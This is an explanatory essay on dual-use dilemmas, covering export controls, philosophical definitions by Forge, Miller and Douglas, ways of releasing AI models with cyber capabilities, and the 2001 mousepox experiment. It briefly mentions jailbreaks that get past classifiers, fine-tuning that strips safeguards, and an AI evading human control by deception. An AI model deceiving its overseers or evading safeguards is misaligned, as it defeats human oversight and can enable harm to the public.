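# Dual-use dilemmas: their defining conditions and the release of AI models

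## What dual use means and what it means to release a model

A dual-use dilemma is a moral choice about making or releasing something. The choice is hard because enabling the good uses also enables the harmful ones. The idea developed in debates over biology and weapons, and it now comes up whenever a company decides what to do with a powerful new artificial intelligence (AI) model.

In the spring of 2026, the American AI company Anthropic had to decide whether to keep its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to itself, share it with a few organizations or sell it to everyone. The model was very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in. Anthropic reported that it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure. A company that maintains an operating system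 looks for such flaws to repair them and a criminal gang looks for them to exploit them, but both do the same work until they find one. Anthropic first shared the model with a group of organizations that maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence of what the defenders gained. It compared the large American technology firms in the project with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. But the release was restricted, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the attackers had had the model too.

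The skill an attacker needs is falling. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. The search took six hours. Otto reported the flaw, but someone else might have sold it.

### Two senses of "dual use"

The older sense of the term contrasts civilian use with military use. Hähnel (2024) points out in *Conceptualizing dual use* that it comes from export control and only later moved into science. Håvard Rustad Markussen outlines the history in *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, COCOM, to control the export of sensitive goods and research to the Soviet bloc and China. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it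 in 1996. Its 42 member states undertake to control the items listed in a manual of some 250 pages and the transfer of knowledge about how to use them.

Such controls can cover ordinary things. Norwegian law treats the scanning electron microscope, which laboratories all over the world have, as dual use because it can be used to study the aluminum alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material. In 2019 the Norwegian authorities arrested a professor who had let four Iranian doctoral candidates into a laboratory with such a microscope. A district court imposed eight months in prison, but a higher court acquitted the professor.

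Legal definitions of dual use are broad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), describes a dual-use item as one that has civil applications and also applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's 2021 regulation covers anything, including software, that has both civil and military uses. Hähnel objects that the European definition determines which goods count as dual use without explaining what they have in common.

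The newer sense contrasts good use with harmful use, whoever the user is. It became common in the life sciences after 2001. That year Australian scientists reported that they had made an unusually lethal mousepox virus, and a few months later someone mailed anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. *Dual-use decision making* says policymakers took notice after these two events. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council used both senses in its report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report opened with a "dual use" dilemma in which the same technologies can serve human betterment or bioterrorism, and later gave the arms-control meaning, civilian technology that also has military uses. One of its examples was live vaccines, since many of the methods researchers use to weaken a virus for a vaccine also have offensive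 applications. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit the committee with introducing the phrase.

The new sense of dual use came with a new concern about research itself. Export controls mainly cover goods and the know-how that goes with them, but a published result can do harm even if nobody ships anything. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the 2004 committee's focus on research as a departure from earlier policy.

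*The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, gives several reasons why "military" does not simply mean "harmful" and "civilian" does not simply mean "good". A highly lethal poxvirus would make a poor military weapon because it would be very difficult to control after release, though an apocalyptic cult might find that acceptable. A drug that relieves post-traumatic stress is good both on and off the battlefield. Most people, pacifists aside, accept that a country may have some weapons for its defense. The article concludes that the old sense of dual use (military and civilian) is mainly strategic and the new one (harmful and good) is mainly moral.

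The moral sense of "dual use" is the one that produces dilemmas, but it could cover almost everything, since someone can do harm even with a kitchen knife or a coffee machine. Hähnel uses the term "intentionalist" for the view that virtually any object is dual use, depending only on what a person intends to do with it. The concept is of little help unless it is limited to things that have both important good uses and seriously harmful ones. The relevant harm comes from misuse, which is deliberate or culpably careless harmful use by someone other than the maker.

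### General-purpose models and dangerous capabilities

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over many examples until the model produces the kind of output the developer wants. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them, the right software and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone's permission.

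Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, is much cheaper and takes less expertise. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that was rare in its original training data. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. Anthropic attributed the strength in security of one such model, Mythos Preview, to its broader ability with code, reasoning that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix the flaws in it. If so, a developer can end up with a very effective tool for hackers by making a model better at programming.

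A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. The closest thing to an official definition is in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The report uses the term "dual-use foundation model", taken from a 2023 presidential order, for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Another example, evading human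 control by deception, is a different kind of danger because the harm could come from the model's own behavior, without anyone misusing it.

The definition applies even when the developer has added technical safeguards. This is sensible, because safeguards stop users from drawing on a dangerous capability that the model still has. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the company made available to the public in June 2026. Part of the model's training teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Staff review past use for patterns of misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation and block the model's response when a request or an answer looks harmful.

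Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. A request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from its owner or from a thief, and the wording may be identical. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably innocent. As a result, the system sometimes refuses to help honest programmers with their work. Some users still get past the safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing a request to evade them, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

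### Ways of releasing a model

Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. A developer can do this in several ways, which differ in how much control it keeps afterwards.

The most cautious course is to withhold the model. The developer then sees every use of it, can retrain it at will and has no release to reverse, although someone could still steal the weights. The public can still benefit from a withheld model, but only through the work the developer chooses to do with it. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports critical flaws that an unreleased research model found in widely used browsers and operating systems.

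Developers can also limit access to vetted users. By June 2026 the leading companies were converging on this approach for their most cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two releases that autumn followed this approach. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of defenders, according to Kovacs' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers out of concern that in the wrong hands it could supercharge cyberattacks, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

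Anthropic has gone furthest in grading access. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and sets out three tiers for security professionals. Defense Access is for work such as analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on a client's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a limited set of verified organizations. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of 50 cyber tasks. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

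Under an arrangement like this, the developer can still adjust the safeguards for each group of users or end a customer's access. It can also monitor use. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic required users in the program to let it retain their data. The main weakness is vetting, because a dishonest applicant who passes gets the capability with few safeguards. Vetting also leaves people out. Mosk notes that the restricted release of Mythos Preview opened a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

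Public access through the developer's own servers is a much wider form of release. Anyone can open an account and send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program calls on another), but the weights and the logs stay with the developer. For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions a requirement that the company keep customers' data for 30 days, which allows it to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks.

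A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and restored access on July 1. Every user then had the changed version, with no choice in the matter. But a developer can't recall a hosted model's output, so if the model has already written someone a working attack, the attack still works after the model goes offline.

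When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download them. NTIA's report sets out the consequences. Users can fine-tune the model for purposes the developer never had in mind, and a hostile user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and distribute the altered copy. The developer cannot see what users do or take the weights back. It can ask a website to remove the file, but people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control. Very large models are a partial exception, because most people who want to run one have to rent space in a commercial data center, where a legal demand may have some effect.

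These losses of control are closely tied to the reasons people want open weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company, but this also prevents the company from monitoring how the hospital uses the model. NTIA also credits open models with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research and reducing a few large developers' control of the market.

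A developer can also move between these options by releasing a model in stages, starting with a few users and widening access as the risks become clearer. But once it has published the weights, it cannot go back to vetting that model's users.

A developer with a model like Mythos Preview has to decide who gets the capability and how much of that decision it wants to be able to reverse. This may be difficult without being a dilemma. Many products do some harm when misused, and their makers sell them without moral qualms. Philosophers have tried to distinguish dilemmas by how closely the benefit and the harm compare, whether a harmless version would work as well, and whether the choice changes anything, given what others will do anyway. Which of these features make a dual-use choice a dilemma, and which of them apply to releasing an AI model?

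## The conditions for a dual-use dilemma and what each excludes

Some philosophers have defined dual use to establish which items deserve the label, so that governments can regulate them. Others have defined it to describe the choice a scientist faces when good work might help someone else do harm. An item can be dual use without putting anyone in a dilemma, so a list of conditions for the dilemma has to draw on both kinds of definition.

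### Defining the item and defining the choice

Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, defines an item (a piece of research, a technology or a physical object) as dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. Its primary purpose must be something other than weapons. Forge uses "threat" to mean that some group intends the bad use, so an object can be dual use in one place and not in another. For example, a pair of scissors becomes dual use at an airport's security gate and stops being dual use at the exit from the baggage hall.

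The philosopher Seumas Miller has defined a dual-use item more than once. Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, compares three definitions. The narrowest moral definition requires the harmful use to involve weapons of mass destruction. Another uses the old contrast between military and civilian purposes. Miller prefers a third, on which the harmful use either involves weapons or causes large-scale harm without them, because some experiments make a virus spread more easily, and a person could do terrible harm with such a virus without turning it into a weapon. Miller's earlier chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), further required that the harm be very great and that the science or technology offer a new means of doing it.

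Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe the dilemma as a choice that arises because the same piece of research can sometimes be used for harm as well as good. The researcher means well, but other people might misuse the work. A thief might steal a dangerous virus from the laboratory, or a government might use the published results in a weapons program. They therefore distinguish the original users, who do the research or apply it as the researchers intended, from secondary users, who use it for another purpose. A government that can fund or stop the work may face the dilemma too.

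This leaves open how hard the choice has to be. The philosopher Thomas Douglas is more exact in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013). He imagines a scientist in 2030 who discovers a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on outdated laboratory machines. Doctors already use such viruses against some cancers and infections, and publication could bring the treatments to poor countries. But every major military and terrorist group has access to the machines, and one of them could make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity. Douglas first defines a "dual-use dilemma" to fit cases like this one and then a broader "dual-use problem", each in four clauses.

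| Clause | Dual-use dilemma | Dual-use problem |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | A scientist chooses whether to produce or spread a scientific output, such as knowledge or a technology. | An agent chooses between two or more alternatives that influence whether the output comes about or spreads. |
| The uses | The output has good and bad uses, and the scientist cannot eliminate the risk of bad use without making good use less likely. | The output has good and bad uses. |
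| The trade-off | Enabling the good uses therefore conflicts with preventing the bad ones. | The same conflict exists, because any alternative that makes good use more likely, relative to some alternative, also makes bad use more likely. |
| The doubt | It is therefore unclear whether producing the output is morally right. | Given the trade-off and any other moral considerations, it is unclear which alternative is morally right. |

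Douglas had three reasons for the broader version. Journal editors and policymakers face the same kind of choice as scientists. Reasons other than good and bad uses can also matter, such as a promise to publish or respect for free speech. And people who think they have only two options usually have more. For example, a scientist could publish part of a result, or publish all of it to a restricted readership. Strictly speaking, a choice among three or more options is not a dilemma, but Douglas points out that it can be just as much of a quandary.

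A year later, Douglas (2014) gave a shorter definition in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. An agent faces a dual-use dilemma when they are considering a project or policy that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge has both morally desirable and undesirable uses, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead. This definition drops the clause about the trade-off. The omission affects cases where someone finds a safe way to proceed (see the discussion of harmless variants below).

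### Six conditions

Together, these definitions yield six conditions. At least one author states each of the first four as a condition. The last two are reconstructions, because the authors come close to them without stating them as conditions.

1. A weighty good use. The thing has an important beneficial use. Miller assumes benefits on a large scale. Douglas asks only for some good use, and Forge only that the primary purpose should not be weapons.
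2. A grave harm by new means. Someone could use the thing to do very great harm in a way that was not possible before, or not on that scale. Miller's 2013 chapter has both parts of this. Forge asks for a weapon but not a new kind of weapon.
3. Harm through other people's misuse. The harm would come from what someone else does with the thing. Miller and Selgelid build their account on this, and Forge also has a secondary use by others in mind.
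4. No harmless variant. No available option keeps the benefit and removes the harm. This is the second clause of Douglas's dilemma.
5. Comparable weight. The moral reasons for and against, after allowing for probability, are close enough that neither side clearly wins. This is a reconstruction from Douglas's clause about doubt and from what Miller calls a dilemma in the narrow sense.
6. Difference-making. The choice changes how much good or harm occurs, given what others will do anyway. This is a reconstruction from Douglas's remarks about applying the definition to real cases.

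The first three conditions concern the thing and what people might do with it. A thing that meets them is dual use in a morally serious sense. The other conditions concern the position of the person who has to decide, so two people with the same discovery might not both meet them.

### The good use and the harm

Some dangerous things have no good use, so restricting them poses no dilemma. Forge gives the example of nuclear waste, which a terrorist could pack around explosives to make a "dirty bomb". It needs careful storage, but no one gives up anything valuable by locking it away. Forge treats samples of anthrax and smallpox in much the same way, while granting that scientists might learn something useful from them. Miller and Selgelid list any experiment with the smallpox virus among those that can raise a dual-use dilemma. The two positions are compatible because the samples need secure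 storage either way, and the dilemma is about whether to run experiments that might lead to better defenses but might also let the virus escape or reach people who would misuse it.

The condition on harm excludes everyday objects such as the baseball bat, which Miller used as an example in 2013. Someone could hit a person with a bat, but the harm is small in scale and people have long hit each other with solid objects. The first explosives, by contrast, offered a new way to hurt people, and a large enough bomb could hurt many people at once.

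The machete, the example in Miller's 2018 book, is a less straightforward case. Farmers use machetes, and killers used them in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The harm in Rwanda was enormous, so a condition about total harm would not clearly exclude machetes. The condition therefore has to consider how much harm the thing lets a person or a small group do, and whether they could already do it. This excludes machetes partly because one person can do only limited harm with one, but also in large part because people have killed with blades since ancient times.

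Novelty is also the more disputed part of the condition. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer and an ingredient of improvised bombs. Such bombs are not new, but Forge counts ammonium nitrate as dual use because some countries, including Australia, already control its supply to prevent them. The disagreement makes sense because each author has a different aim. A regulator has good reason to keep track of fertilizer, but a farm supplier who checks a customer's license and sells a few bags does not face a moral dilemma.

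Miller's wording allows for means that are new in quality or in quantity. The scientist's discovery in Douglas's story can therefore count as "new" even though smallpox is a very old disease, because it gives many more people access to it.

### Whose misuse counts

Miller excludes guns from dual-use dilemmas, despite the great harm they do, because they are designed to do harm. When someone shoots a person, the harm comes from the gun's primary use, even if the shooting is in a good cause. Forge also excludes weapons, on the assumption that all weapons innovation is bad, including work for the national defense of friendly states. Forge acknowledges that the paper doesn't argue for this assumption.

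Douglas's definitions have no such exclusion. A new rifle is a technology with good and bad uses, at least for anyone who thinks the police or an army are sometimes justified in shooting. The case for leaving out guns is therefore weaker than the case for leaving out baseball bats, and weaker still when guns are compared with some of the research that everyone wants to include. Miller and Selgelid mention scientists whose immediate purpose was to produce something dangerous, a way to make a vaccine ineffective, so that they could improve the vaccine. The difference seems to be that a police officer's gun protects people by injuring someone or threatening to, while the experiment protects people through what it teaches, without anyone having to fall ill.

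An accident is not dual use in Miller's sense either. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station was a large-scale disaster, but there was no "secondary evil user". Miller excludes accidents even when they involve unethical behavior, such as negligence about safety. The 2013 chapter thus requires malevolence, and it links this requirement to a moral principle against giving malevolent people the means to do great harm. The 2018 book also uses the phrase "malevolent use" when it introduces the definitions.

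Other authors also include careless use. Douglas mentions the "intentional or negligent release" of germs that scientists' knowledge has made possible. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) suggests the criterion of a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. The wider version suits a dilemma better. An amateur might follow a published recipe for a dangerous virus out of curiosity, ignore the safety instructions and let the virus escape. The scientist deciding whether to publish the recipe has as much reason to worry about this person as about a terrorist.

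If negligence counts as misuse, Chernobyl can be excluded only because nobody put the reactor to a second use. The operators were at fault and were not the reactor's designers, but the harm came from its intended use going wrong. The amateur with the recipe, by contrast, is using the scientist's work for a project of their own.

The condition also excludes much of what people find objectionable in AI. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language technology that draws on a survey of professionals in the field, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research products that their makers developed without harmful intent. This definition leaves out unintended harms, such as the gender stereotypes that machine translation can reproduce. These harms may be serious, and a developer may have to fix them, but they arise when the product does its ordinary job, without the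 developer helping anyone who means harm.

### No harmless variant

If a scientist can get all of the benefit and none of the harm, there is no dilemma. Otto, the reporter who found a flaw in a website plugin, could have posted a working attack online. Reporting the flaw to someone who could fix it served the plugin's users at least as well, without giving anyone the means to exploit it before it was fixed.

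Miller and Selgelid think people should look hard for options like this. In this approach, which they call "designing-in ethics", people design a third option that avoids the dilemma instead of weighing two bad ones. Their example is publishing research in a way that lets only people with security clearance repeat the experiments, and only as far as checking the results requires. They say this lets us keep the benefits and avoid the harm. That seems too optimistic for their example, since scientists without clearance could neither check the work nor fully build on it. The example is a partial variant, which removes some of the harm but also some of the benefit.

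Most real alternatives are partial forms of release, and a small example with invented numbers shows how they affect a dilemma. Suppose a laboratory can release a discovery in full, release it without the most dangerous details, give access only to vetted users, or delay release until defenses improve. Each option has one score for the good it would enable and another for the harm, both already adjusted for probability.

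| Option | Good | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 60 |
| Redacted release | 70 | 20 |
| Vetted access | 60 | 8 |
| Delayed release | 60 | 10 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Vetted access does as much good as delay and less harm, so it dominates delay. The laboratory can therefore rule out delay without deciding how much good makes up for how much harm. Good and harm could even be measured in different units.

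No such argument eliminates the other three, because among them more good always brings more harm. Moving from vetted access to redacted release adds 10 points of good and 12 of harm, and moving from there to full release adds another 30 of good and 40 of harm. A harmless variant would score 100 for good and 0 for harm, and it would dominate every other option in the table.

The sensible way to read Douglas's "dual-use problem" is to drop dominated options first and then ask whether the trade-off remains, because adding a poor option does not make a hard choice easy. Suppose that delay scored only 55 for good, with harm still at 10. Vetted access would then make good use more likely than delay does and bad use less likely. If delay were kept as an option, the third clause, read literally, might fail, because not every gain in good use would bring an increase in bad use.

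A variant also has to be available to rule out a dilemma. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article about Latin America, treats the search for safer approaches with similar benefits as part of the dilemma itself. Similarly, in Douglas's 2014 paper, an agent can "resolve" a dual-use problem by assessing the likely uses and deciding whether to proceed, or "escape" it by changing the circumstances, for example by developing a new means of preventing misuse. On the 2013 definition, someone who already had such a means, and could use it without hindering the good uses, would not have faced the dilemma. The two accounts are consistent if the condition covers only the options a person has at the time. A safeguard that nobody has invented yet does not remove the dilemma, though the prospect of one may be a good reason to delay the decision and try to develop it.

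### Comparable weight

The laboratory in the example has no harmless variant, but it may still have an easy decision. If a point of harm counts for as much as a point of good, the net scores are 52 for vetted access, 50 for redacted release and 40 for full release. If harm counts for half as much, the scores are 56, 60 and 70, and full release is best. Redacted release scores highest only when a point of harm counts for between 0.75 and about 0.83 of a point of good. Withholding the discovery, which scores 0 for both good and harm, is best only if a point of harm counts for more than 7.5 points of good. Someone who is confident about how much weight to give harm can therefore calculate the answer. The decision is hard when the best options have similar scores or when nobody knows what the weight should be.

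Miller accepts that many so-called dual-use dilemmas, perhaps most, are not dilemmas in the narrow sense of a choice between two equally problematic options. There may be several options, one of them fairly obviously better to any reasonable and morally sensitive person. Miller still uses the word for situations in which every option has some significant moral cost. This is too broad for picking out hard choices, because nearly every important decision has a significant cost, including many that nobody should hesitate over. Requiring exact equality, however, would exclude almost everything, so requiring comparable weight is a compromise.

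The condition concerns the reasons for and against, which depend on more than the size of the outcomes. Suppose a result is certain to save ten lives and has a one in a thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills ten thousand people. The possible harm is a thousand times greater than the benefit, but on average each comes to ten lives. Multiplying size by probability like this gives the expected value, which is one way to compare the reasons, though some people will want to give more weight to avoiding a catastrophe. Other reasons have little to do with outcomes. Douglas mentions the value of knowledge for its own sake and the commitments a scientist has made, and Miller and Selgelid suggest that the rights of people living now may override future benefits.

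The condition excludes any case in which the reasons for one option clearly outweigh the reasons for the other. Miller and Selgelid hold that scientists should presumably not do research that has a high probability of leading to substantial loss of life. Such research may have real benefits and no harmless version, and giving it up may be painful, but the scientist knows what to do. A manufacturer of garden tools also knows what to do, because the tools' benefits clearly outweigh the risk of misuse.

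#### Strict and epistemic dilemmas

Philosophers writing about moral dilemmas in general often require more than a choice between closely balanced options. In the standard account, discussed by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Terrance McConnell among others, a person is morally required to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother arriving at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. This is a strict dilemma because her duty to each child is equally strong. In an epistemic dilemma, one requirement does override the other, but the person cannot tell which.

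A strict dilemma needs a duty on both sides, and there is good reason to doubt that dual-use dilemmas meet this condition. Hähnel quotes the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's view that the basic question in a dual-use dilemma is whether going ahead would be permissible, given the risk of misuse, and not whether it would be obligatory. If scientists may publish but have no duty to, they can always avoid wrongdoing by not publishing. Some cases may involve a duty to publish, since a scientist with a cure for a disease that is killing thousands of people can hardly treat publication as optional. But this duty has to be shown for each case, and a general appeal to the benefits of science is not enough to establish it.

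Douglas's definitions require only that the right choice be unclear, so an epistemic dilemma satisfies them. Most of the examples look epistemic, because nobody knows how likely a terrorist group is to use a published method, or how many patients the method will help. The psychologist Michael Smithson, in a chapter of the Rappert and Selgelid volume, shows how such ignorance can prevent even someone with settled values from deciding. Suppose a regulator would restrict a line of research unless the odds against misuse were better than ten to one, and experts put the odds between five to one and fifty to one. Because that range includes the regulator's threshold, the probabilities alone give no reason to prefer either restricting the research or leaving it alone.

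More evidence might settle this case, so the regulator might do well to wait for it. More evidence would not resolve a strict dilemma, because the two duties would still conflict even if the scientist knew every consequence of publishing and of not publishing.

#### The small-improvement test

Comparable weight could be read as meaning that the reasons are equal, or nearly so. Philosophers test whether two seemingly matched options are equal by making one slightly better and asking whether it is now better than the other. If the options were exactly equal, even the slightest improvement would be enough.

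Consider a person who cannot choose between redacted release and vetted access in the table because they do not know how to weigh good against harm. If one more hospital passes the vetting, the good score for vetted access rises from 60 to 61, which makes it clearly better than before. Yet the person may still be unable to choose between it and redacted release. If so, they did not judge the original options equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would make it the better one. They also did not judge either original option better, since they could not choose between them.

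Philosophers disagree about what this result shows. Joseph Raz took it as a mark of incommensurability, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be compared, and calls the relation between them parity. John Broome has suggested that it is often just vague which option is better. A more basic objection is that the test may detect only ignorance. Someone who has no idea which of two options is better will usually still have no idea after one is slightly improved, even if one of them is in fact far better.

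The objection is strong in dual-use cases, where much is unknown. One way to answer it is to imagine that the laboratory knew exactly which patients each option would help and which attacks it would enable. If its staff then agreed at once, the dilemma was epistemic, meaning that it came from missing facts. If they still could not choose, and one more hospital still made no difference, the difficulty would come from the values themselves, unless the staff were merely unsure how much weight to give each value. If it did come from the values, it would be a mistake to let a minor advantage decide the matter, as it rightly would in a tie.

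### Difference-making

None of these definitions includes a condition about what other people will do anyway. Douglas's "dual-use problem" comes closest, because it requires the alternatives to influence whether the output is produced or spreads, but that influence might be very slight. In a simplified example, Douglas stipulates that no one else will ever produce the knowledge, but he drops this assumption for real cases. If someone else might make the same discovery, holding back does not eliminate the risk, so the scientist has to compare the gamble of proceeding with the gamble of holding back.

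The condition excludes cases in which publishing or withholding the information would make hardly any difference. Forge puts the basic method for making ammonium nitrate at the level of first-year chemistry, and the details of the industrial process are so widely available that trying to restrict them is pointless. If a chemist left the method out of a textbook for fear of fertilizer bombs, the omission would not prevent any bombs or reduce farmers' harvests.

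There is also no dilemma when the choice makes a difference only to the good use or only to the bad one. If terrorists already have a method and hospitals do not, publishing it helps the hospitals and adds little to the danger, so the case for publishing is easy to make. If only the hospitals have it, publishing adds to the danger and helps them little, so the case against publishing is easy to make. Someone who looked only at the method would see a dilemma in both cases, because it still has an important good use and a seriously harmful one.

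Not everyone will accept difference-making as a condition. A scientist might refuse to publish a recipe for a deadly virus, even if a rival were certain to publish it the next day, on the grounds that it is wrong to hand a murderer a weapon, whoever else is offering one. For this scientist, the conflict between helping patients and arming killers remains even when the recipe will be published either way. Those who think only consequences matter will reply that the scientist has no dilemma about whether to publish, only a preference about who does.

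## The mousepox experiment of 2001 and responsibility for misuse by others

A scientist who refuses to publish the recipe for a deadly virus, whatever a rival does, feels some responsibility for murders that someone else would commit. In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) says the main moral question about dual use is how far scientists are responsible for such misuse. Philosophers often discuss this question using an experiment by Australian scientists who wanted to protect grain from mice.

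### From pest control to smallpox

Australia has a plague of mice about every four years. Cohen (2002), in *Designer Bugs*, puts the cost of each one at roughly $75 million in lost grain production. Ron Jackson, a virologist in Canberra, began work in 1988 on a virus that would make pests infertile. Scientists had released a different virus in 1950 to kill Australia's rabbits. It killed 99 percent of them at first, but the rabbits grew more resistant and the virus weaker until it killed only about half. Jackson hoped a virus that sterilized animals would keep working. He and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw tested the idea on mice using mousepox, a virus that is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox.

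An early version sterilized 70 percent of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two other strains. In January 1998 the team gave an altered version to ten mice from one of those two strains. These mice normally survive even the most lethal known form of mousepox, but by the end of the month all ten were dead. The team then tried the virus on vaccinated mice, and many of those died too.

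Accounts differ on how many mice died. The abstract of the original paper (Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues, 2001, *Journal of Virology*) gives no percentages, reporting only "high mortality" among genetically resistant mice and "significant mortality" among recently immunized mice of the same kind. Cohen, who interviewed Jackson, reports ten deaths out of ten without the vaccine and 60 percent with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* also reports ten out of ten, but says over 60 percent of the vaccinated mice died. *Dual-use decision making* says the virus killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 percent of the resistant ones, which is hard to reconcile with the original abstract because the vaccinated mice there were also resistant.

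The deaths of the vaccinated mice were alarming because mass vaccination would be the main defense if anyone released smallpox again. The World Health Organization had eradicated the disease by vaccination, and routine vaccination had then stopped. However, nobody had shown that a similar change to the smallpox virus would have the same effect in people, and an attacker would also have needed the virus, which officially existed in only two laboratories.

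Jackson and Ramshaw were unsure whether to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they asked colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. The head of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, asked the government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the treaty against biological weapons. That test was easy to meet, since the treaty allows work with a peaceful purpose, such as pest control. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives a better reason: the government thought it safer to publish because it worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be.

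The paper appeared in February 2001. Jackson recalled that some journalists thought nobody should have done the research, while others praised the scientists for being open about it. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University who had led a study of engineered germs for the US government, told Cohen that on balance the Australians had done everyone a service. The experiment gave him an example of the danger he had warned about, which critics had dismissed as science fiction.

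### Providing the means

In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Miller treats the case as a paradigm of dual use and gives the scientists two options. They could do the research to develop a treatment that would sterilize mice and so combat mouse plagues. Or they could refrain, because the work might produce a highly virulent mousepox and so help terrorists make a smallpox virus that could overcome existing vaccines. In his summary, the scientists would intend to do good but could foresee that their work would give others the means to do evil.

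The scientists could foresee more at each successive decision. Before the experiment, they told the reviewers that a virus lethal to the mice might result, but they thought this unlikely because earlier mice had resisted mousepox so well. By the time they infected vaccinated mice, ten animals had already died. When they published, they knew that the virus could defeat a vaccine. Miller's summary therefore fits the decision to publish better than the decision to do the research, although his two options are about the research.

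Miller uses a "no means to harm" principle, which he derives from the more basic duty to do no harm, to explain why providing the means is wrong. Under this principle, a person should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the person does not intend to provide them. The principle assumes that the means would allow great harm and that the people who get them will do such harm if they have the chance.

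The second assumption was fairly safe in 2001, at least for some people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to acquire anthrax and carried out attacks with the nerve gas sarin. The first assumption was much less certain, because the result was in mice.

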